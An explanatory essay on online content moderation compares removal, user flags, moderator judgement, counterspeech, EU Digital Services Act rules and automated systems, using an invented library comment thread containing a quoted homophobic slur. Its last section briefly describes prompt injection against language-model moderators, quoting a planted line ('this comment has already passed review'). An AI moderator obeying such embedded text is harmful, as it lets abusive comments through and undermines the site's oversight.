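# Removing, flagging or answering hostile comments: automated moderation, human judgement and the censorship question

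## Removing, flagging and answering a hostile comment

Websites that let the public comment have to deal with comments that insult or threaten other people. This work is called content moderation, and most public argument about it is over whether to take a comment down. A site can also leave the comment up until a reader complains and a person judges the complaint, or leave it up permanently and answer it.

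An invented thread shows how these choices differ. A town newspaper announces on its page that the public library will host an evening for gay and lesbian residents. One reader comments, "Queers are disgusting. Keep them out of the library." A second reader quotes the words "queers are disgusting" and says whoever wrote them should be ashamed, since a gay man has run the library's chess club for ten years. Further down, a gay resident writes to a gay friend, "Front row for us disgusting queers. I'll bring biscuits."

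The first is a *hostile comment*, one that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group. It is also *hate speech*, a hostile comment that attacks people for traits such as race, religion or sexuality. The other two repeat its wording but are neither. The biscuits comment contains a *reclaimed slur*, a slur that members of the group it once attacked now use to show pride or belonging. Stigmatized groups do this to strip such words of their power to harm, according to *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram.

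A site acts on its rules, though, and a comment can be hostile without breaking them. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids calls to exclude people from public spaces because of their sexual orientation, so the first comment would break it. If the comment had instead said that gay people are mentally ill, Meta would have let it stand, because the policy allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. The policy also lets people quote hateful words to condemn them, and use slurs about themselves, if their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the comment. The chess club comment and the biscuits comment are therefore safe from removal only if the moderation system correctly identifies what their writers meant.

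### What each response does to the thread

*Removal* means taking a comment down, or suspending its author, so that others can no longer read it. If the newspaper removes the first comment, people who open the thread later will still see the insult quoted in the second reader's reply, but not the original comment. Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, lists as one side effect of removal that a site must either delete the replies too or leave them without their context. Removing the second comment would silence the person who objected, and removing the third would penalize two gay residents under a rule meant to protect them.

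Software that relies on particular words could easily take down all three. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the automated moderation tool on the live-streaming site Twitch. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but removed all of these messages when the researchers added slurs to them. A tool like that might well remove the biscuits joke and miss a slur-free demand to keep "those people" out of the library.

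A *flag* is a user's report that a comment breaks a rule. A *moderator*, paid or volunteer, then decides what to do about the comment. The first comment is easy to judge once somebody flags it, but it may stay up if nobody does. A reader who skims the second might flag it, but a moderator who notices the quotation marks will leave it up. The third is harder because it matters that both friends are gay, and the only clue to that for a moderator who sees the comment by itself in a list is the word "us".

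A *counter-response* is a reply or attached note that opposes a hostile comment without removing it. Researchers call such a reply *counterspeech*. The second reader's comment is a counter-response, so a clumsy removal system can delete answers like it along with the insults. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found that the detection models they tested on Twitter data mistook tweets that quoted or mentioned hate for tweets that expressed it.

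In *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) give made-up examples of different replies to a comment that immigrants are "stealing our resources". One reply cites what migrants contribute to public finances, another tells the commenter to stop using racist slurs, and another asks whether the complaint also covers immigrants from rich countries. Any of these approaches would suit the first comment in the library thread. Replying to the biscuits comment in the same way would mean lecturing two gay people about homophobia. Their comment would stay up, so this would harm them less than removal, but both responses would mistake their comment for a hostile one. People who answer hostile comments therefore still have to work out which comments are hostile.

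### Counting the mistakes

A *wrongful removal*, or false positive, is the removal of a comment that broke no rule. A *miss*, or false negative, is a rule-breaking comment that the site leaves untouched. Suppose the newspaper receives 1,000 comments in a week, 20 of which break its rules, and its software removes 25 comments, 15 of which broke a rule. The other 10 are wrongful removals, and 5 rule-breaking comments are still up.

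*Precision* is the share of removed comments that broke the rule, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking comments that the site removed, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The software wrongly removed only about 1% of the 980 acceptable comments, but four in ten of its removals were mistakes because so few comments broke the rule. Rule-breaking comments may be even rarer on a large platform. Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages.

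Both measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, doubts that anybody does for hate speech. Engineers can improve a system's accuracy at telling dogs from muffins because people can agree on which one a picture shows. People do not agree on what counts as hate speech, so a system may look inaccurate because its critics have a different view of the rule. One response is a *community audit*, in which the people affected by a moderation system choose the test cases and judge the right answers. For the library thread, that would mean asking gay residents whether the biscuits comment should have been removed.

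### The usual path of a comment

On a large platform, a new comment usually goes through *automated moderation* first. This software scores comments against a rule and removes, hides or queues them. The score above which the software acts is the *threshold*, and lowering it will generally catch more hostile comments but also cause more wrongful removals. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a second system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Feerst gives the example of a platform that blocks an image automatically when its model is more than 95% confident that the image shows nudity; the platform could instead send the image to a person for confirmation. YouTube divides comments into public, held for review and likely spam, according to *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on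 protecting moderators from the material they have to read.

Many automated moderation systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A newer method, *policy-as-prompt*, gives a language model the written rule to apply to each comment.

Comments that pass the software appear in the thread, where readers may flag them. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) notes that on smaller sites a flag can be as informal as an email or direct message to whoever runs the site. Larger sites collect flags in a queue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes the queue on Reddit, a discussion site whose communities rely on volunteer moderators. It holds comments that users have reported, comments that match patterns a community has written into a tool called AutoModerator, and material from Reddit's own spam detection. From the queue a moderator can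 approve a comment, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread. Most of the 110 moderators surveyed for the paper said they regularly leave the queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions, as a moderator would need to do for the biscuits comment.

Meta is cutting the number of its paid reviewers, which its undated page *Detecting violations* puts at over 15,000. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June 2026, citing the news site Axios, that AI already did half of the company's content review. Whether the change has improved moderation is disputed. Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).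 Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. When Meta (2026) announced more advanced systems in March, its examples of what they would catch were scams and illegal content. Average accuracy can rise because a system gets better at catching scams, even if it gets worse at judging jokes. Figures by language would help settle the question. The Oversight Board noted that, as of June, Meta had not yet shared the accuracy data the Board had asked for in a form that would allow comparison across languages.

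A user whose comment is removed can usually appeal for a second decision. In *Slurs in Positive Context* the Oversight Board dealt with five such appeals. One came from a Facebook user in Ecuador who had called a friend "my cholo" in a comment about a singer's next tour. The word is a derogatory term for Indigenous and mestizo people, some of whom have reclaimed it, and the user explained that it was an affectionate greeting. Meta restored this comment and the four other posts only after the Board brought the appeals to its attention. By the time a comment is restored, the conversation may have ended.

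Many hateful comments stay online after all of these stages. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The tweets date from just before Twitter changed hands in late 2022, so the figure is weak evidence of the platform's current practice, but it does count against the idea that platforms remove most of what their rules forbid.

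### Measures short of removal

Meta's *Transparency Center* sums up the company's approach as "remove, reduce and inform", and the last two cover much of the ground between taking a comment down and doing nothing. Goldman catalogues about three dozen possible penalties, all of which at least one service has used. Several would fit a comment thread:

- A warning label beside the comment, or a warning screen that readers must click through. Twitter used such notices for rule-breaking tweets by officials that it kept up in the public interest.
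- Reduced distribution, in which the comment stays up but the site ranks it lower or stops recommending it. *Do Not Recommend?* describes platforms doing this to material that they find offensive or risky but that does not warrant removal under their guidelines.
- A temporary lock, either on the thread, so that nobody can add to it, or on one user's ability to post. YouTube has frozen uploads for seven days after a user's second warning.
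- Editing out the offending part. One blog reserves the right to strip the vowels from nasty comments, which leaves them just about legible and rather silly.

These measures can do more than their names suggest. Locking the library thread would stop further insults, but it would also stop anyone else from defending the chess club organizer. The extreme form of reduced distribution is the shadowban, which leaves a comment visible only to its author. A shadowban is therefore a removal, and the author may never find out about it. Goldman also counts counterspeech as a penalty when the site itself supplies it, for instance by attaching a fact-check to a false story.

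### Who is affected

The first comment in the library thread names nobody but targets every gay resident who reads the page. Most other readers are *bystanders*, people who read an exchange without being its author or target.

Removal takes down the author's comment, and suspension may cut the author off from a whole account, including posts that broke no rule. Removal spares targets who have not yet seen the insult, but Goldman points to evidence that it harms some victims of harassment who have, because it hides the proof of what happened to them. Bystanders who arrive after the removal see neither the insult nor anyone's disapproval of it.

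If a site waits for users to flag a hostile comment, targets and bystanders have to read it before they can report it, and then a moderator has to read it too. Moderators read such comments all day, and tools like the one in *HateBuffer* are meant to reduce the strain.

A counter-response leaves the insult where the target can see it, but also shows that somebody objected. It may change the commenter's mind, though Chung and colleagues think the best audience is often people without firm opinions, and in a comment thread many of those will be bystanders. Good replies still take time and some skill to write, and people who write them regularly are exposed to the same material as moderators.

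Advocates of answering think protecting free speech justifies these drawbacks. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018), in *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, trace the idea to Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech, and they present counterspeech as a way to tackle online hate without harming that freedom. Chung and colleagues write that it may reduce the effects of abuse "without impinging on free speech". The claim to be tested is that a site which answers hostile comments and leaves them up does not censor the people who wrote them, and also avoids the bias of removal, under which some groups lose more of their legitimate comments than others.

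## How to use user flags and moderator judgement

A flag records that one reader objected to a comment. Before acting on it, a site has to decide how much weight to give the objection and then get a moderator's judgement, which can also be wrong.

### What a flag can express

Crawford and Gillespie (2014) found in *What is a flag for?* that most reporting tools let users say very little. The simplest was on the video service Vine, where one click reported a video and the user could not give a reason or withdraw the report. The *New York Times* gave readers of its comment threads a short menu of complaints, such as vulgarity or going off topic. The *Guardian* required readers to type something in a box before they could submit a report. YouTube had a menu, a second menu and then space for 500 characters.

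The menu limits what people can complain about. Flickr treated a flag as a claim that a photo had the wrong rating, so users had no way to say that a photo should not be on the site at all. Crawford and Gillespie also point out that no site offers a flag for something troubling but worth keeping. A gay reader of the library thread might feel that way about the first comment and want the newspaper to leave it up and reply, but could not request this by flagging it. Flagging also leaves no public record for other readers to discuss.

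A flag doesn't show whether a post broke a rule or a user just disliked it. In 2011, Facebook removed a still of two men kissing in the British soap opera *EastEnders* after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content. Critics noted that kisses between men and women stayed up, and Facebook restored the picture and apologized. The users who flagged it may have been sincere, but the rules allowed the picture.

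Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags give sites free labour and a way to justify their decisions, since a site can claim to be acting on its users' wishes. That justification is weak because people who flag are a self-selected group, and users who see a post and don't mind it have no button for saying so.

### From flags to a queue

A site stores each flag with its date and category. It can then combine all the flags on one comment into a single item, so that a moderator reviews the comment only once. Software sorts the items, and the moderator can usually approve the complaint, deny it or escalate it to somebody else.

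Moderators often have more items than they can read, so the order of review matters. Crawford and Gillespie describe YouTube reviewing some categories immediately, such as sexual content involving minors, because platforms have strict legal duties to report child abuse material. YouTube might review graphic nudity before drug abuse. A sensible ranking would combine the probability that a comment breaks a rule, the harm it would do and the number of people likely to see it.

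The number of flags is a poor substitute for that probability. Busy threads collect more flags because more people read them, so three flags from 50 readers are stronger evidence than three from 50,000. Flags also vary in quality, as a small calculation can show.

### How much three flags are worth

In the newspaper example, 20 of the 1,000 weekly comments (2%) break the rules. Suppose a typical reader flags half of the rule-breaking comments and a tenth of the acceptable ones, which makes her five times more likely to flag a comment that breaks the rules. If she reads all 1,000, she flags 10 of the 20 rule-breaking comments and 98 of the 980 acceptable ones. Only 10 of her 108 flags are right, so a comment she flags has about a 9% chance of breaking the rules.

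Suppose three readers review the comments independently. The chance that all three flag a rule-breaking comment is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which gives 2.5 such comments on average. For an acceptable comment, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which gives 0.98 on average. The probability that a comment with all three flags breaks the rules is therefore 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.98), or about 72%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a random comment breaks the rules are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by five, so they are 5 to 49 (a 9% chance) after one flag, 25 to 49 (34%) after two and 125 to 49 (72%) after three.

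This multiplication works only if the readers decide separately. If the three belong to a group chat and have agreed to flag the same comments, the second and third flags will follow the first whatever the comment says. The three flags are then no more evidence than one, and the probability is 9%. A newspaper that automatically removed any comment with three flags would be right about seven times in ten if the flags were independent, but only about one time in ten if they came from the group.

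Even 9% may be too high. A group that flags everything a particular person writes is as likely to flag her good comments as her bad ones, so its flags don't help identify the bad ones and the probability stays at 2%. Social media creators call this tactic mass reporting. Attackers, some using automated tools, report a creator's posts in bulk to get them taken down or the account banned, and the creator has few ways to get help from the platform.

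For this reason, sites give more weight to flags from people who act independently. They can look for accounts that repeatedly flag the same comments within minutes of each other, and count each such group as a single flagger. They should still read the comment, because gay residents who saw the first library comment, shared it with friends and all rightly reported it would also look like a coordinated group.

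Sites also have reason to weight each reader's flags by that reader's record. Suppose moderators have upheld 45% of one reader's past flags. That gives odds of 45 to 55, about 40 times the starting odds of 1 to 49. Two ordinary flags together multiply the odds by 25, so a single flag from this reader is stronger evidence than both. YouTube announced a version of this in 2014, when it named "super flaggers" who could report up to 20 videos at a time, including a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police.

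However, a reader's record is reliable only if the moderators' decisions behind it are sound. If the newspaper's moderators keep removing jokes like the one about the biscuits, readers who report such jokes will earn excellent records, and the newspaper will trust them more each month. It would be safer to calculate records only from decisions that a second moderator has checked.

### Comments that nobody flags

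Waiting for several flags can also leave many rule-breaking comments up. In the example, all three readers flag only 2.5 of the 20 rule-breaking comments on average, so a three-flag rule would leave 17 or 18 up. Real readers are likely to flag far less than half of the rule-breaking comments they see. One deepfake discussed below was in a Facebook album that drew more than 5,000 views but only two reports.

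Awkward tools may be part of the reason people don't report hostile comments. The British research centre REPHRAIN cites a large representative survey in which 69% of people thought platforms should make it easier to report harmful content. This figure measures demand for better tools, not how much goes unreported. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag, argues that platforms often design flags without enough thought for the people who rely on them. People also have little reason to keep reporting comments if they never learn the outcome. Facebook lets users follow what happens to a report, while YouTube only thanks them, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on flagging.

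A lack of flags is weak evidence that a comment is acceptable, especially when everyone in the thread agrees with the insult. Moderators can check for missed violations by reading a random sample of unflagged comments. If they read 200 and find no violations, the newspaper can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of its unflagged comments break the rules.

### Meta's move to user reports

In January 2025 Meta began to rely much more on user flags. Its automated filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but Meta now focused them on illegal and "high-severity" content and waited for somebody to report less severe violations. It also raised the level of confidence its systems needed before they removed anything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the change a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts (Tech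 Policy Press transcript, *Mark Zuckerberg announces major changes to Meta's content moderation policies and operations*).

Wrongful removals did fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and said the company had since halved the number of mistakes in the United States. By *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction had passed 75%. Meta then began to publish worldwide precision figures. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

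The number of mistakes seems to have fallen further than the rate. A rate of 8 or 9% in 2026 is a small improvement if 10% of removals were wrong in December 2024, but a large one if 20% were. The comparison is rough, because the 75% figure is for the United States and the precision figures are global. Still, part of the fall in mistakes must come from removing less, since fewer removals leave fewer chances for error. Social Media Today made this point about the second quarter of 2025, when Meta's enforcement against bullying dropped steeply.

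It is harder to tell whether more bullying got through. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, which Meta said was largely because changes in reviewers' training and workflow affected how they labelled the sample. In 2026, Meta reported that prevalence had stayed consistent across most problem areas, and it did not list bullying among the exceptions.

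These figures suggest that the change did little harm, but Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Bullying and Harassment* explains that the measure includes only bullying that a reviewer can recognize without a deeper understanding of context. Meta relies on user reports for bullying because it is so personal. A cruel nickname that only the victim and her classmates understand could become much more common without affecting the published number.

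A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, found a much bigger change. CCDH researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. The comments came from the six months before and after Meta's changes, and the researchers used an AI system to find likely violations, according to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. Bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900, Ynetnews reported in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

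Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, and that it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report in advance, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta's figures and the CCDH's can both be accurate, because abuse could multiply under politicians' posts while barely changing the average across everything people view on Facebook.

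The study is weaker evidence about what caused the rise, because it had no comparison group, such as users of another platform whose rules had not changed. Meta's changes coincided with the start of Donald Trump's second term, when people may have been angrier with Congress anyway. Counts can also rise because people comment more. Even so, a fourfold rise in threats is too large to dismiss, and Meta had not meant to relax its rules on threats.

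### The deepfake that nobody reviewed

Relying on user reports works only if somebody reads them. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a realistic video, apparently made with AI, that a Facebook user posted in November 2025. In it, a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another user reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and again no human looked at it. The councillor also reported it to law enforcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026).

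The other user then appealed to the Board, which brought the video to Meta's attention. Meta's specialists concluded that it broke no rule, but in September 2026 the Board overruled them and ordered Meta to remove it. The queue was therefore only part of the problem, because a reviewer who had seen the first report and reasoned as the specialists did would still have left the video up.

The category on the report was also wrong. The Board agreed with Meta that the video did not break the bullying rules, which give public figures less protection than private individuals. It ordered removal under the Hateful Conduct policy because a majority thought the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. Someone harmed by a post will naturally report the harm to herself, and may not notice that the post breaks a rule protecting somebody else. A moderator should therefore check a flagged comment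 against all the rules.

According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta said it had not removed the post as misinformation because none of its Trusted Partners, a network of outside organizations that alert it to risks, had flagged it as false and likely to contribute to imminent harm. Giving extra weight to expert flaggers is sensible, but a local councillor is unlikely to have one watching her page. Meta also cited the post's low engagement as a reason not to label it, but five thousand views could be a lot in one Scottish council ward, even if it is very little on Facebook.

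The Oversight Board also considered a sexualized Instagram video, reportedly AI-generated, that Meta's own system had picked out as potentially harmful and likely to spread. Two users reported it and one appealed, but no human reviewed it. These cases show that a post can go through detection, reports and an appeal without anybody looking at it. They don't show how often Meta ignores reports, because the Board chooses cases that raise important problems.

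Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board wants Meta to prioritize AI content when users report it. That would have helped the councillor, but it will delay other reports unless Meta also adds reviewers or speeds up its reviews.

### What moderators add

Moderators can look beyond the queue for context, and most of those in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey regularly do. A moderator who lives in the library's town may even know the two friends in the biscuits exchange.

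Moderators can also use discretion. The newspaper's moderator could remove the first comment, keep the chess club reply and ask its writer to paraphrase the insult. If the first commenter has been polite for years, a private message might work better than a suspension. Large companies give paid reviewers much less discretion, because thousands of people using their own judgement would make inconsistent decisions.

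### Where moderators err

Paid reviewers make many mistakes even with detailed rules. Zuckerberg estimated that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) applied that rate to about 3 million flagged items a day, which gave about 300,000 mistakes daily. The figure predates Meta's current systems, and the company is now replacing many of these reviewers with AI.

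Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about the rule. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked internet users to judge tweets about refugees and gave some of them a definition of hate speech. Agreement scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the definition did not improve them. Trained moderators would probably agree more. But the Oversight Board's members had months, expert staff and a written policy, and they still split over the councillor's video. The minority thought it attacked her supposed views rather than refugees, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

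Training changes what reviewers see as a violation. Meta largely attributed the rise in bullying in late 2025 to newly trained reviewers labelling the sample differently. If so, reviewers would have judged the same posts differently before and after the training.

A site can check how consistent its moderation is by giving two moderators the same comments without telling either what the other decided. A high rate of agreement alone is weak evidence of consistency. If 2% of comments break the rules, two moderators who each rejected 2% at random would still agree 96% of the time, because both would approve nearly everything. A test on flagged comments is more informative because the right decision is in doubt.

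Another problem is that volunteers often moderate communities they care about. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) found in *Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation* that Reddit moderators were more likely to remove comments from users whose politics opposed their own. Moderators may well do this without noticing, since insults to their own side tend to seem worse. Hiding the commenter's name and history would reduce the bias, but would also hide the context needed to recognize the biscuits joke. One compromise is to judge the comment alone first, then read the thread and record any change of mind.

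The workload makes careful judgement difficult. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, estimated from moderators' logs that Reddit's volunteers worked a total of at least 466 hours a day in 2020, worth $3.4 million a year at market wages. A tired volunteer with a long queue has an incentive to skip reading the thread and judge the comment by its worst word.

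The material can also make moderators ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Much of what they reviewed was violent or sexual, and worse than a newspaper's comments, but a moderator who belongs to the group under attack reads insults about herself all day. Rotating moderators off the worst queues and letting them decline a category of comments both help. Giving all the homophobic comments to a site's only gay moderator, because he understands them best, puts a heavy burden on him.

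### What a sound appeal needs

Flaggers and moderators both make mistakes, so users need a way to challenge the result. The digital rights group EFF recommends that users be able to add context and that a human moderator decide promptly. The writer of the biscuits comment could save it by explaining in one sentence that he and his friend are gay. Without that explanation, a second moderator would repeat the first one's guess.

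The second moderator should ideally decide before seeing the first one's reasoning. People who reported a comment also need a way to appeal, because otherwise appeals will reveal only wrongful removals and never the hostile comments that moderators left up. For example, Meta's initial review left up an image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil. According to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026), the company found the violation and removed the image only after the Oversight Board brought the post to its attention.

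A successful appeal should also correct the source of the mistake. Meta once added a cartoon to a database of banned images, and its systems then removed copies of it from many users' posts. Of these users, 215 appealed, and 98% of the appeals succeeded, but each success fixed only one post. Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case, so its systems kept removing other copies.

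### The European Union's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much of this. Under Article 16, any service that hosts users' content must let people report illegal material electronically. A notice should explain why the material is illegal and where it is, and usually include the sender's name and email address and a statement of good faith. The service must tell the sender what it decided and whether it used automation. A notice requires much more information than a flag, and it covers only illegal material, so it may not apply to a hostile comment that breaks a site's rules.

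Article 17 protects commenters by requiring a service to give them a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their comment or suspends their account. The statement must set out the facts, the law or rule that the service applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. A shadowban is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database.

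Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, whether it removed their comment or rejected their notice. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. The Scottish councillor could not use these rules because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide and charge users little or nothing. Their decisions do not bind the platform. In July 2025 one such body, User Rights, overturned TikTok's decision to leave up a video that somebody had reported in April, according to the Irish news site Gript. The video told Syrians in Germany it was "time to say goodbye". Outside review can therefore lead to more removal as well as less.

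According to the European Commission, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People mostly pursue cases they think they can win, so this figure is not the error rate for all moderation decisions. Still, outside review is worthwhile for users who pursue a dispute.

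Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to notices from *trusted flaggers*. A national regulator can give an organization this status if it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms still decide for themselves whether the material is illegal. The organization must publish a yearly report on its notices, and can lose its status if too many are inaccurate. The Act does not require independence from government, so a police unit could qualify, as one did under YouTube's scheme.

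Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 to 22 unless they run one of the very largest platforms. The Act's preamble also suggests that an online newspaper's comment section can be exempt because it is a minor feature of the main service. A town newspaper in the EU would probably still need a notice procedure and would have to give reasons for its removals. It could offer an appeal voluntarily, and with 25 removals a week, a second person could reread every removed comment.

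## How to set the rule and threshold of an automated system

A newspaper that removes 25 comments a week can ask a second person to reread them all, but a site with a million comments has to leave most decisions to software. Whoever runs the software chooses how it applies the rule and how likely a violation must be before it acts.

### Word lists

The simplest automated moderation compares each comment with a list of banned words or phrases and removes or holds any comment that contains one. The operator can read the whole list, change it in seconds and tell a commenter which word or phrase caused a removal. A plain list produces no score, so it has no threshold to set.

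Commenters can easily evade a keyword list. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the audio company Spotify, notes that minor alterations were enough to get past early keyword filters. Writing "qu33rs", for example, would get past a filter that looks only for "queers".

Banning phrases instead of single words prevents some wrongful removals. If the newspaper bans "queers are disgusting", its software will remove the insult in the library thread and leave up the biscuits joke, which puts the words in a different order. But it will also remove the chess club reply, which quotes the insult, and it will miss "queers disgust me".

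Banned-word lists still work for words that almost nobody on a site uses innocently. Before banning a word, the operator can search last month's comments for it and count how many matches broke a rule.

### Trained classifiers and Perspective API

A *classifier* is software that learns from examples. People label thousands of comments as breaking the rule or not. The software converts each comment into numbers and uses adjustable weights to combine them into a score. Training changes the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then scores new comments and removes those that score above a threshold the operator picks.

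OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the rule itself and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. If the newspaper's labellers mistook jokes like the one about the biscuits for insults, the classifier would learn to remove such jokes even though the written rule allows them. Changing the rule means relabelling examples and retraining the classifier, and Palla and colleagues say relabelling old data is often impractical.

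The best-known classifier for comments is Perspective API, which Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gave each comment a publisher sent it a score between 0 and 1. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the score reflected how similar the comment was to ones that people had called "toxic" or likely to make someone leave a conversation. Google tested the system with the *New York Times*, whose moderators read about 11,000 comments a day before publication. This work was so slow that the newspaper allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles. Perspective's scores helped the moderators sort the comments.

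Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models made too many errors. The project suggested using its scores to help moderators choose what to review, or to show authors how their comments might come across. However, the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for a commenting system, by default rejected comments that scored above 0.8.

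*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective was free and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Operators could see the scores and choose a threshold, but they controlled little else. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test sentences with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A newspaper could therefore have kept its threshold at 0.8 and still ended up with much laxer moderation. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a comment, so an insult after that point had no effect on the score.

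Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues found no replacement with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures.

A site that switches models should not carry over its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 may mean something quite different in the new model. It is safer to keep several hundred of the site's own comments, with moderators' decisions on each, and test any new model on them before relying on it.

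### Language models that receive the written rule

With policy-as-prompt, the operator gives a language model the rule in words. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta do this. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and can include its author's biography and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a probability. The operator compares the probability with a threshold, as with a classifier.

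The newspaper could give such a model the whole library thread and a rule with exceptions for quoted insults and reclaimed slurs. A capable model should recognize the quotation in the chess club reply, and it might infer from the word "us" that the biscuits joke is about its own writer. To change the rule later, the newspaper could edit a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of comments.

Detailed rules can keep a language model from flagging too many posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers had also judged. Models given only short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flagged posts.

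However, an operator who can read the rule can't be sure that the model will follow it. Replacing a policy's paragraphs with bullet points can noticeably change a model's decisions, according to Palla and colleagues. Majumdar and colleagues had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Each model cited only about half of the 177 rules. Some of the others may not have applied, but the models also differed on which rules did. Gemma often labelled a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled the same post acceptable and cited the exceptions. A newspaper that switched from one model to the other could therefore remove different insults without changing its policy.

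*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) raises two further problems. The model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority over the operator's. Commenters can also try *prompt injection*, writing text that the model may treat as an instruction, such as "this comment has already passed review". The paper concludes that language models should only assist people with moderation, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a decision. A site with a million comments could hardly have a person decide on each one, but it can take responsibility for its software, as it would for a word list, and have people decide the appeals.

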